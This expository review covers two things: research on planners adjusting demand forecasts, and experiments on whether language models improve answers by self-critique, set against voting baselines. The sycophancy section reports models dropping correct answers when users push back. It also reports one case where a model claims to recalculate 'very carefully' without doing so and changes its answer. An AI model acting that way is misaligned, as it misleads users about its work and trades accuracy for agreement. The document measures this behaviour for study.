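Because four companies are a small sample of firms, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, gathered publicly available data on about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and analyzed them in the same way. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products, though results differed between datasets. Upward adjustments were again more likely to make forecasts worse, while downward adjustments, especially large ones, usually helped.

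The reanalysis only weakly supports the usual argument for letting planners intervene, which is that they know things the software doesn't. Planners seemed to respond to cues that were irrelevant or not very informative. According to a 2023 version of the paper that Doherty quotes, the main influences on a change included the software's current forecast, its last error and the planner's own previous change. One adjustment tended to lead to another, usually in the same direction.

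None of the datasets recorded why planners made their changes, so the researchers had to infer the reasons. A planner who raised a forecast two months in a row could have been acting out of habit or responding to a promotion that ran for both months. Few companies keep good records of these reasons. In Fildes and Goodwin's survey of forecasters, 69% of companies claimed to record the reasons for adjustments, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively.

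Experiments can avoid this problem because the experimenter knows what information people had. *Information use in supply chain forecasting* reports two experiments in which forecasters received a baseline forecast, the average increase in sales from a promotion, and other details about the promotion. The details distracted them from the average, and they misread the information they had. An adjustment may therefore not be useful even when the forecaster has relevant information.

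In the reanalysis, correcting the adjusted forecasts for bias made them more accurate. Planners' mistakes were regular enough that a firm could correct some of them afterwards without banning adjustments altogether.

### Objections to forecast value added

Doherty, head of communication at the supply-chain optimization company Lokad, thinks firms should use forecast value added once, to show overconfident planners how poor their changes are, and then drop it in favor of automation. Doherty's main objection is that a good score can come from luck as well as insight. If a marketing manager at an apple seller raises the forecast because of a new slogan and sales go up, the manager gets the same credit whether the slogan or something unrelated caused the increase.

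Michael Gilliland, whose 2010 book made the method widely known, had already answered part of this by warning that results from a single period prove nothing and that firms must collect data until chance is an unlikely explanation. Doherty replies that no amount of data can confirm the reason behind a change.

A firm can learn whether a planner's changes improve forecasts without knowing why the planner made them. If the changes improved 600 out of 1,000 independent forecasts, luck would be very unlikely to explain the result, since the typical chance variation around 50% is only 1.6 points. But the forecasts may not be independent. A hot summer can raise the sales of hundreds of drinks at once, and a planner who happened to be optimistic that month will look skilled on all of them, so it helps to count months and events as well as forecasts. The reason for a change matters more when a firm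 wants to know whether a good record will continue.

Doherty also cites the M5 forecasting competition, which used Walmart's past sales. The 50 best methods all used machine learning, and a student with little forecasting knowledge built the winner. This is good evidence that firms could have better software, which would leave planners less to fix. But the competition did not test the software against Walmart's own staff, who might know about next month's plans.

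Two of Doherty's other points are harder to answer. If a firm judges a department by its value added, the department has a motive to make changes just to look useful. Also, a more accurate forecast may not make the firm more money. Gilliland accepts a mild version of this second point, that a one-point gain in accuracy may not pay for the analyst who produced it. Doherty would go further and measure every change by its financial effect.

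### Choice of cases

Company records keep the software's original forecast, so anyone can compare it with the planner's. But the comparison can mislead, because firms record sales rather than demand. Suppose the software forecasts 600 units, the planners cut this to 500 and the firm stocks 500. If customers want 600, the records will show sales of 500, and the planners' forecast will look perfect. This could make downward changes look more accurate than they were, though spare stock reduces the problem.

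A larger limitation is that planners choose which forecasts to change. The records show the effect of changes to forecasts for the products planners picked, but not what would happen if planners reviewed every forecast or worked under different rules. Large changes do well partly because planners make them when they have relevant information, so telling planners to make larger changes would probably make forecasts less accurate. The records also don't show what profit the firm would have made using the software's forecasts, because it acted on the planners' forecasts.

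Which of a model's recommendations people override can depend heavily on other people's interests. *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*, by Choi, Forker and colleagues in the accounting magazine *FM*, describes a car-parts retailer whose managers overrode 48% of a model's recommendations on which parts each shop should stock. The researchers estimate that about four in five of these overrides, or 38% of all decisions, were probably mistakes. Downward changes made up 7% of the overrides for company-owned shops but 37% for shops with independent owners, who were more careful with cash and suspected the model of being a sales ploy. This led to worse stocking decisions.

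### Field experiments on overrides

Because people usually choose which forecasts to adjust, researchers can run an experiment that sets in advance which products people may override. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) did this at a chain of spare-parts shops. An algorithm set stock levels, using a forecast as one input. For some products it ran without human intervention, and for others the chain's merchants could change the forecast first. Letting them do so raised profit by 4.92% on average.

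Most of the gain came from the products that had earned the most gross margin the year before. In Kesavan and colleagues' web appendix, which covers 17,476 products and 24 merchants, the top tenth of products by that measure accounted for 66% of the net gain in profit and the top fifth for 97%. In some of the lower-margin groups, the merchants' changes reduced profit. The chain could have kept nearly all the benefit and spared the merchants most of the work by limiting their changes to the top fifth.

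The merchants' changes were about the right size overall, whereas the manufacturers' planners had made their upward changes far too large. The appendix separates the variance that the merchants' changes added to the forecasts (2,361) from the part that offset the algorithm's errors. Keeping about 87% of each change would have been best, by the same calculation used for the planners. The merchants' changes therefore removed much more error than they introduced.

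Profit and accuracy rose together for high-margin products and for new products with growing sales, but the two were only loosely related. Merchants raised profit more on products from large suppliers than on those from small ones, yet the drop in error on the large suppliers' products could have been due to chance. This supports Doherty's point that firms should measure money as well as error, but it counts against the conclusion that they should automate, since the merchants made the firm money.

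An earlier experiment at a car-parts retailer had the opposite result. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020) reports that merchants' overrides cut profit by 5.77%. These merchants overrode the tool's decisions, while those in the later experiment changed a forecast and let the algorithm calculate the stock. People may do less harm when they supply a fact and leave the calculation to the software. But neither experiment compared the two arrangements directly, and the tools may have differed in other ways. In both experiments, merchants did well with products whose sales were still growing. Software has little history for such products, so a merchant's knowledge is more useful.

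A third experiment is evidence against the idea that people help most when the future is uncertain. Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023), in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, studied a consumer-goods company that supplied a large Chinese online retailer. They randomly assigned 1,888 products to forecasts by a machine-learning system alone, forecasts that experts could change at two of the six steps in the process, or forecasts that experts could change at every step. Human intervention helped most with long-range forecasts under low uncertainty and least with short-range forecasts under high uncertainty.

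These findings may be consistent if "uncertainty" refers to two different things. A new product is uncertain because it has no sales history, and a person may be able to supply the missing information. When an old product is uncertain because its sales are erratic, a person may mistake random variation for a pattern. Revilla and colleagues' result also needs repeating under calmer conditions. Their experiment ran for 50 weeks, but they analyzed only the last week, which fell in April 2020, early in the covid pandemic.

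### How planners react to AI forecasts

Most of the planners in the company records were correcting forecasts from simple statistical methods, and people may treat a forecast differently when they believe it comes from AI. In *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that moved from a traditional forecasting model to an AI system. The retailer's records alone couldn't separate the effect of the new system from the effect of its label, because both changed at once, so the researchers also ran two laboratory experiments.

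With both kinds of system, planners lowered forecasts when the system had been forecasting too high and raised them when it had been too low. They reacted more strongly to errors from AI, even when the two systems performed equally well. McKinley and colleagues think people expect more of AI and so are more disappointed when it is wrong. Planners also noticed when a system became more reliable, and made smaller changes to its forecasts.

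McKinley and colleagues do not report whether the stronger reactions made the forecasts more accurate. Whether they did depends on the kind of error. If an AI system keeps overestimating sales of the same product, a planner who cuts its next forecast sharply will probably improve it. If last month's error was mostly due to chance, the same cut will add a new error, larger than the one a planner who expected less of the system would have added.

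## Experiments that ask a model to reconsider its answer

An experimenter can require a language model to review all its answers to questions whose correct answers are known, then count how many the model corrects and how many it changes from right to wrong. Company records, by contrast, show the effects of changes only where planners chose to make them.

The usual experiment follows the three steps described earlier: answer, critique and revised answer. The best-known early results, from 2023, looked very good.

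### Early gains and the answer key

Self-Refine, a method by Madaan and colleagues, had a model critique and rewrite its output over several rounds. *Beyond Output Critique* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method's average gain was 20% across tasks, but modest in mathematics. Reflexion, by Shinn and colleagues, had a model write notes on what went wrong in a failed attempt and read them before trying again. Kim and colleagues used a similar loop and reported gains of about 7% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and about 15% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

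In both Reflexion and Kim and colleagues' method, the answer key decided when the model should stop revising. Huang and colleagues ran the experiments with this oracle stopping and then without it:

| Model and benchmark | First answer | Revised, with answer key | One round, no key | Two rounds, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
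| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

Every score rose with the answer key and fell without it. The gains with the key are less impressive than they look, because CommonSenseQA questions have five options, and someone who knew only which answers were wrong could fix about half of them with two random guesses each. That would take GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached by reflecting, and GPT-4 to 91%, well above its actual 85.5%.

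Losses without the answer key varied a lot. GPT-3.5 lost only 1.2 points on GSM8K, where it left about three quarters of its answers unchanged. Its accuracy collapsed on CommonSenseQA, probably in large part because the wrong options there often sound somewhat relevant. The prompt included the instruction to "find problems with your answer", and the model often switched to another option.

### Prompts that tilt the comparison

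When the first prompt is poor, self-correction can improve answers even without an answer key, as in CommonGen-Hard, the concept-list task described earlier. Madaan and colleagues, who introduced the task in the Self-Refine paper, reported that self-correction raised the share of concepts included from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues repeated this with the same prompts and a version of GPT-3.5, the share rose from 53.0% to 61.1%. With their clearer first prompt, the first attempts included 81.8% of the concepts, and self-correction lowered that to 75.1%.

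The wording of a request to revise can also bias the result against self-correction. In *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) argued that the accuracy losses Huang and colleagues found came from prompts that hinted the first answer was wrong. In one example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered "field" when asked where you can find a snake in tall grass. When told to find problems with its answer, it reasoned that snakes also live in forests and switched to "tropical forest". It kept "field" when the prompt asked it to verify whether its answer was the most appropriate one.

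Liu and colleagues used neutral prompts and set the temperature to zero. GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA then rose from 75.92% to 76.00% when the model gave its verdict before its reasons, and to 76.49% when it gave its reasons first. On the benchmark's 1,221 questions, that is one more correct answer in the first case and seven more in the second. This is good evidence that leading prompts caused most of the earlier collapse, but very weak evidence that GPT-3.5 could improve its answers by reviewing them.

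Some models still lost accuracy when the prompt was worded neutrally. Huang and colleagues had already tried three feedback prompts on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, an open model from Meta, also at temperature zero. The mildest prompt was "Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation". With it, GPT-4-Turbo fell from 91.5% to 91.0% on GSM8K, a difference of one question in the sample of 200. Llama-2 fell from 62.0% to 58.0% after one round and to 41.5% after two.

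Wan and colleagues later retested Self-Refine and Reflexion on four newer models and five tasks, without an answer key. The average scores after one revision were:

| Model | First answer | Self-Refine | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% | 25% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 36% | 34% |
| o3-mini | 73% | 70% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69% | 61% | 55% |

Only GPT-4o gained from either method. But Wan and colleagues were promoting a rival method and may have put less work into the older ones. Some of the losses also look like technical failures. Another method in the comparison, which has the model write itself a checklist, lowered o3-mini's score on one task from 87% to exactly 0%, a drop that bad reasoning alone is unlikely to explain.

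Their own method has the model write out the problem's variables, constraints and structure before trying again. It raised the average for all four models, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 30% to 54%. The first attempt had no outline, so part of the gains could be the CommonGen-Hard effect again. Writing the outline before the first answer might work just as well.

### Answers that are easy to check

If models fail at self-correction because they can't judge their own answers, they should do better where judging is easy. Stav and colleagues tested this in 2026 with five models and seven sets of tasks. One set was the logical formulas described earlier, which are hard to solve but simple to check. Two came from BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning puzzles, and one from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The other three were word games. On the first four, accuracy changed as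 follows (in percent, before and after revision):

| Task | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical formulas | 34.6 → 65.0 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 60.7 → 82.9 | 97.0 → 100 |
| BBEH, open answers | 17.0 → 25.7 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 80.9 → 82.3 |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 27.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 84.0 → 85.1 |
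| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.5 → 12.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 13.5 → 20.0 | 16.5 → 23.5 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

The last column combines two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro on Humanity's Last Exam and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro elsewhere.

On the formulas, revision removed about two thirds of the errors on average and almost never made a right answer wrong. Mistral Large corrected half of its wrong answers and made 6% of its right ones wrong, while Claude Haiku 4.5 made none of its right answers wrong. But on the multiple-choice puzzles, Haiku changed 38% of its right answers to wrong ones, slightly more answers than it corrected.

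The gains on Humanity's Last Exam may have little to do with the model checking its answers. Haiku got 11% of the questions right at first. After revision, it kept fewer than a quarter of those correct answers and fixed 12% of its wrong ones. A model that ignored its first answer and guessed again would get similar results.

Stav and colleagues also compared the many kinds of puzzle within BBEH. They had two other models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, rate how easy the answers to each kind were to check, and compared the ratings with the average gain from revision. The rank correlation was 0.65, where 1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly. The correlation between the gain and how much reasoning the puzzles needed was 0.54. Puzzles that scored low on both, such as recommending a film, showed little gain or a loss. The ratings measure the models' ability to check answers only indirectly,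 but the pattern fits the results on the formulas.

But revision doesn't always improve accuracy, even when answers are easy to check. One of Wan and colleagues' tasks was the Game of 24, in which the player must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. A solution takes seconds to check, yet DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 85% to 52% under Self-Refine, which turned nearly half of its right answers into wrong ones. Either the prompts or the scoring went wrong, or the model didn't check its solutions.

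Codenames is a word game with no single right answer. A player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. When Stav and colleagues asked Haiku to reconsider its clues, it changed about 99% of them and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models improved. A model that changes nearly every answer isn't choosing which ones to revise, and anyone can see this without an answer key.

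### Twenty-nine open models

Zhang ran a wider test in 2026 on 29 models whose weights are public. The models answered questions from GSM8K, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and Corr2Cause (questions about whether a causal claim follows from a list of correlations). Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

These counts weight small and large changes equally. On BoolQ, 18 of the 28 changes were smaller than one point, but Devstral 2, a coding model, fell from 91% to 30%. Random guessing would score about 50% on yes-or-no questions, so this model probably stopped giving answers in a form the scoring program could read. Zhang counted unreadable answers as wrong.

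Llama-3.1-8B gained the most on GSM8K, rising 25.5 points, from 17.4% to 43.0%. It corrected 381 wrong answers, but the large net gain hides that it also changed 19.1% of its initially right answers (44 of 230) to wrong ones.

But those first answers were surprisingly bad. Yang and colleagues had measured 71.0% on the same benchmark for Llama3-8B, an older model of the same size. In Zhang's experiment, 18 of the 28 models started below 50%, including one with 70 billion parameters. The set-up probably made the first answers worse. In one run that Zhang checked, half of the first attempts ran out of space before the model had finished reasoning. A second attempt can then correct errors that a better first attempt would have avoided. If Llama-3.1-8B had started at 71% and had fixed wrong answers and spoiled right ones at the same rates, revision would have lowered its accuracy by about 3 points.

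The gains on Corr2Cause are also hard to interpret. Three models started at exactly 84.77%, the score they would get by answering "no" to everything if that share of the correct answers were "no". The revision prompt asked models to reconsider whether the correlations supported the claim, which encourages a "no". Qwen3-Coder rose from 56.1% to 83.7%, but it may have reasoned better the second time or just become more inclined to answer "no".

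In a separate experiment on BoolQ, Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions for revising the same first answers. One was neutral, two urged the model with increasing force to keep its answer, and two urged it to switch. Average accuracy fell with all five, but least with the neutral one. The stronger instructions to switch led models to change more additional answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

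Zhang also tried to predict which answers were worth revising. The alternatives were to keep every first answer, to revise every answer, or to use a "gate", a small program that looks at the first answer and decides whether to ask for a revision. The gate can see how confident the model was in its words and whether the answer was in the right format, but not whether it was correct. It learns from examples where the outcome is known. Its results were mixed:

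| Model and benchmark | Keep all | Revise all | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 77.8% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder, Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

With the gate, revision helped Qwen2.5-7B instead of harming it. The gate added almost nothing for Llama-3.1-8B, and it prevented a gain of nearly 28 points for Qwen3-Coder. Picking one of the three policies for each model and benchmark still produced lower scores than the first answers in 10 of 82 cases.

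Zhang calls the gate results exploratory. The surviving records don't show that the gate was tuned and tested on separate questions for every model, so the true gains may be smaller. The study also leaves out the leading commercial models and tests different prompts on only one benchmark.

### Finding an error and fixing it

Researchers can plant an error in a solution, or tell the model where an error is, to test separately whether the model can notice errors and whether it can correct them.

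Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 model had written for five kinds of puzzle. For four of the five, they had people without special expertise mark the first mistake, if there was one, and these people agreed with each other almost perfectly. Models did much worse. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, found the first mistake or correctly reported that there was none in 52.9% of cases. Having the models reason about each step separately didn't solve the problem, because they reported more mistakes in solutions that had none.

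Tyen and colleagues then told PaLM 2 where the first mistake was. The model kept its solution up to that point, wrote a different version of the faulty step and continued from there. As a control, the researchers repeated this with a randomly chosen step.

| Puzzle | Wrong answers fixed, true location | Wrong answers fixed, random location | Right answers spoiled, true location | Right answers spoiled, random location |
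|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Closing brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

Giving PaLM 2 the location of its mistake at least doubled the number of wrong answers it fixed on three of the puzzles and raised the number by about 70% on the other two. Right answers could still become wrong, because some solutions contain a mistake and reach the right answer anyway. PaLM 2 was not told what the mistake was, so it "corrected" a solution by trying again from the last sound step. This is a modest ability, but it was enough to fix many wrong answers once the mistake had been located.

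Tyen and colleagues calculate that if revision fixed wrong answers and spoiled right ones at the rates they found on the swapped-objects puzzle, it would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 68.6%, but would lower the accuracy of a model that is nearly always right from 99% to 92.8%. The 92.8% is rough because they estimated the harm from only 45 right answers per puzzle.

They also simulated error finders of different quality. On most puzzles, the error finder had to be right about 60% to 70% of the time before revisions fixed more answers than they spoiled. A small model that they trained to find mistakes beat PaLM 2 on four of the five puzzles but didn't reach that level. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) made the task easier by giving models a correct solution to compare with a student's faulty one, but the models still had trouble finding the error.

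In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) tested small models, with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. When a model got a question wrong, they showed it the right answer and asked it to write itself a hint that didn't give the answer away. The model then tried the question again with the hint. Accuracy rose by an average of only 4.4 points, even though the models retried only the questions they had got wrong and so couldn't change a right answer to a wrong one. Many of the hints were too general, illogical or empty, and longer hints went with smaller gains. Even after seeing the right answer, the models rarely gave a useful account of where their reasoning had failed. Larger models might do better.

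A model may also fail to look for errors it is able to find, as the planted errors in *Self-Correction Bench* showed. In the simplest case, the model corrects a user who claims that 1 + 1 is 3, but when the same claim is already in its own reply, it ends its turn without correcting it.

The benchmark measures this "blind spot" as 1 minus the ratio of the two success rates. For example, a model that fixes 80% of the errors in users' messages and 28.4% of the same errors in its own has a blind spot of 1 − 28.4/80 = 64.5%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that don't reason before they answer, and was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

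The effect is much smaller for errors that models make themselves. When Ken Tsui, who created the benchmark, took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. A planted error is often one the model would never have made, so the model can spot it unusually easily. Most real errors seem to come from things the model doesn't know or can't work out, and attributing the error to someone else doesn't help with those.

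Tests like these also measure only the recovery rate, not the share of right answers that a model keeps. Yang and colleagues, whose break-even figures appeared earlier, call the first "critique" and the second "confidence". Adding "Wait" to a reply greatly improved models' critique on Self-Correction Bench, but every item in that benchmark contains an error, so it can't show how many right answers the same word would lead models to abandon.

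### Feedback from outside

The clearest remedy for a model that can't find its own errors is an external check. When a model writes a program, a computer can run it. If the program crashes, the error message often identifies the faulty line, which is the kind of information that helped PaLM 2. If the program runs but fails a test, the answer is wrong, and if it passes every test, the model can stop revising.

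Stopping when the tests pass works like oracle stopping, but it is legitimate because the programmer will have the same tests when using the model for real work. Huang and colleagues cite experiments by Chen and colleagues in which feedback from running the code significantly improved the programs that models wrote. They describe the computer as a perfect verifier when tests fully specify what a program should do. Few sets of tests do, so a program can pass them all and still be wrong, and nothing then prompts the model to revise it.

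Search engines and calculators can check other kinds of answer. Gou and colleagues found that models verified and corrected their answers much more effectively with these tools than without them. A calculator can expose a multiplication error, but it won't show that the model has misread the question about Christina's gift bags and multiplied the wrong numbers.

Feedback can also be wrong, and Huang and colleagues note that misleading feedback easily sways models. This matters most when the feedback comes from a person, because a user who doubts an answer may have found an error or may be mistaken.

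### "Are you sure?"

A user who asks "Are you sure?" gives the model no new information about the question. Researchers call giving way to users "sycophancy". *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes a model that drops a right answer under such pressure from one that corrects a wrong answer after seeing evidence. Some tests of sycophancy can detect only harm to accuracy. In *Who Flips?* (2026), for example, models read an argument for a wrong option only on questions they had already answered correctly.

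*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) tests how two small models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, respond to several kinds of pushback, including bare doubt, claims of authority and emotional appeals. The models switched from a right answer to a wrong one 41.8% and 43.1% of the time, but from wrong to right only 12.5% and 14.0% of the time. At those rates, pushback lowers accuracy for any model that starts above about 25%. Asking "Are you sure?" swayed the Qwen model more than authority or emotion did, while emotional appeals swayed the Llama model most.

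Larger models seem to do better. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) covers eight models from two families. The ratio of the harm rate to the recovery rate fell steadily with model size, until the two rates were about equal at 7 to 8 billion parameters. Equal rates put the break-even point at 50%, so a model that is right 80% of the time would still lose accuracy if someone challenged all its answers.

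The most careful measurements on recent models are in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* by Huang and Zhang (2026; a different Huang and a different Zhang from those cited earlier). They replayed the same conversations with and without a challenge, about 760,000 times in all. The version without a challenge serves as a baseline, because a model asked to restate its answer may change it anyway. On the hardest arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer without being challenged about a quarter of the time.

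Six models took the arithmetic test. Each had to follow a simple rule that updated two numbers over many rounds, and then say whether one of them ended above or below some value. A user then challenged the answer. Two Claude models reacted in nearly opposite ways:

- **Claude Sonnet 4.6** usually redid the calculation. It showed its working in 15% of replies without a challenge and in 70% to 91% under most of the polite challenges. Around nine in ten of the replies with working ended on the right side. After "I don't think your answer is right", it gave up wrong answers far more readily than right ones, by 65 percentage points.
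- **Claude Haiku 4.5** usually just gave way. When a user said they were fairly confident of the opposite answer, it switched in 98% of the replies where it showed no working, and gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. After a bare "Are you sure?", it gave up wrong answers more often.

In one case, Haiku correctly answered that the final number was below 93.5, although it had calculated 93 and the true number was 87. When the user disagreed, Haiku replied that it would recalculate "very carefully", but it showed no calculation and changed its number to 94. A test that counted only changed answers would not distinguish this reply from one of Sonnet's corrections.

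Huang and Zhang then presented worked solutions to Sonnet as its own earlier answers, some correct and some with one corrupted round. Sonnet corrected the faulty solutions in 57% of replies when the user said the answer didn't seem right, and in 38% when the user asked "Are you sure?" It abandoned the correct solutions in only 6% and 4% of replies, respectively. Huang and Zhang also examined a sample of the replies to faulty solutions. Sonnet named the corrupted round or its true value in 39% of them, and every one of those replies ended with the right answer. This agrees with Tyen and colleagues' finding that the main difficulty in correcting an error is locating it. Haiku never located the error in the sampled replies.

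The study has no usable arithmetic results for its strongest models. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered nearly every question correctly, leaving too few errors to correct, and Huang and Zhang didn't run GPT-6 Astra on the test. They tested all three models on 240 short moral questions, but these have no answer key, so the results show only how stable a model's verdicts are. Opus 5 hardly changed its verdicts. GPT-6 Astra changed its verdict twice in 24,000 replays, both times after being asked "Are you sure?"

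Other recent models were less steady. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its moral verdict about 25 percentage points more often when a user confidently stated the opposite view than when nobody objected. Most of the models ran with reasoning off or at a minimum, so they may behave differently in ordinary use.

GPT-6 Astra changed its answer a little more often when the replayed answer was one it seldom gave. After "Are you sure?", it dropped 8 of 44 such answers. These are too few cases to be confident, but a challenge that adds no information could still help by replacing a first answer that was an unlucky sample.

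## Revising compared with answering again at equal cost

When a model scores higher after critiquing its answers, the critique itself may not have helped. Three rounds of Self-Refine, the critique-and-rewrite method described earlier, take seven model calls. Those calls could instead produce seven separate answers, and choosing the most common one usually raises accuracy without any critique. A revision method is therefore worth the extra calls only if it is more accurate than this vote.

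### How voting turns computation into accuracy

This vote is the self-consistency baseline introduced earlier. The experimenter sends the model the same question several times at a temperature above zero, and a program counts only the final answers and picks the most common one. If seven attempts at the gift-bag problem gave $24 four times, $18 twice and $32 once, the result would be $24.

Voting makes the model's most common answer to a question more likely to be chosen, whether or not it is correct. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question. If its attempts are independent, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of seven 87%. If the model is right only 40% of the time, a majority of seven is right 29% of the time. Accuracy on a benchmark therefore rises quickly at first, then levels off once the vote has settled on the model's most common answer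 to each question.

A vote can use any number of attempts, so its accuracy can be plotted against the number of tokens used. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, plotted this by having each model answer every question 16 times, then repeatedly drawing smaller groups from the 16 answers and taking each group's vote. On the GSM8K arithmetic problems, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 70.1% with one attempt, which took 297 tokens on average, and 80.9% with 16 attempts, which took 4,749.

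Self-Refine used 1,784 tokens per question with the same model, about as many as six attempts, and scored 72.0%, 1.9 points better than one attempt. But the voting curve is at 78.3% for that many tokens, 6.3 points higher than Self-Refine.

### Debate among copies of a model

An early test of this kind concerned debate, a method by Du and colleagues in which several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again. Du and colleagues compared three debating copies with a vote over three answers. Each round of debate adds three more answers, however, so in 2023 Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5 on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems and matched the number of answers:

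| Number of answers | Debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | | 82.5% |
| 6 (one round of debate) | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 (two rounds of debate) | 83.0% | 88.2% |

Debate scored higher than a single answer, which scored 76.7%, and slightly higher than a vote over three answers. It scored 5.2 points lower than a vote over nine answers. Huang and colleagues concluded that debate helped by making the answers agree, which a vote does better, and that the copies of the model weren't correcting one another's reasoning.

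### Small models and mathematics

Mirzaei compared voting with up to seven other methods, using Qwen2.5 models of three sizes. Each model answered 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The table shows two of these methods, Self-Refine and a forced version of Reflexion. Reflexion normally lets the model decide whether to retry, but in the forced version the model always retried three times.

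| Model and questions | One attempt | Self-Refine | Vote at same cost | Forced Reflexion | Vote at same cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0% | 72.0% | 78.3% | 71.3% | 76.3% |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% | 43.3% | 52.3% |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3% | 83.3% | 88.1% | 83.3% | 88.6% |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 61.3% | 58.7% | 63.7% | 60.7% | 64.9% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7% | 88.7% | 92.3% | 87.3% | 92.9% |
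| 7B, MATH-500 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 73.0% | 63.3% | 73.5% |

The single attempts in this table are at temperature zero. Self-Refine scored the same as these in five of the six rows, so its critiques probably did little harm in those rows, but they didn't improve the score either. Using the same tokens for voting would have gained about 4 to 6 points.

No method was reliably better than voting in any of the 36 comparisons. In ten, the method was reliably worse after a correction for testing several methods at once, but only two of those remained reliably worse under a stricter correction across all 36. The consistent direction of the results is more convincing than the number of reliable differences, because all 18 comparisons in which the model always judged or rewrote its own work scored below voting.

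The ordinary version of Reflexion did surprisingly well with the smallest model, scoring 74.0% on GSM8K using only 323 tokens. But the model had classified all of its first answers as correct, so it never retried. Someone who saw only the final accuracy could wrongly attribute it to reflection.

Mirzaei also separated judging answers from producing them. In a method called best-of-N, the model reads eight of its own solutions and picks the best. Taking a vote over the same eight solutions scored 5 to 17 points higher for the two smaller models. For the largest model, the vote scored 1 to 2 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

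The largest model closed the gap mainly by agreeing with the vote more often. Its answer differed from the vote on 8 GSM8K questions and 24 MATH-500 questions. When exactly one of the two answers was right, it was the model's only 20% of the time on GSM8K and 33% on MATH-500. As with a yes-or-no answer, overriding the vote helps only if the model is right in more than half of these cases, so this model would have been more accurate if it had always accepted the vote.

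Some of voting's advantage on MATH-500 came from a limit of 1,024 tokens per reply, which cut off long solutions. Losing a few attempts this way does less harm to a vote than to a method that relies on a single line of revisions. With the 7B model, restricting the comparison to the 109 questions that every method finished reduced Self-Refine's deficit from 6.3 points to 4.5 and moved best-of-N from 2.4 points behind the vote to 2.7 ahead. Those questions are also easier, so neither set of figures is clearly the right one.

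### Reasoning models that repeat themselves

Reasoning models already catch some of their own mistakes while thinking, so they might also revise better. Gu, De and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, using Gemini 2.5 Flash and several smaller open models. They compared up to eight independent solutions with a chain of up to eight in which the model saw its earlier work each time. The tasks were the 30 problems of AIME 2025, an American high-school mathematics contest, and 167 programming problems from LiveCodeBench.

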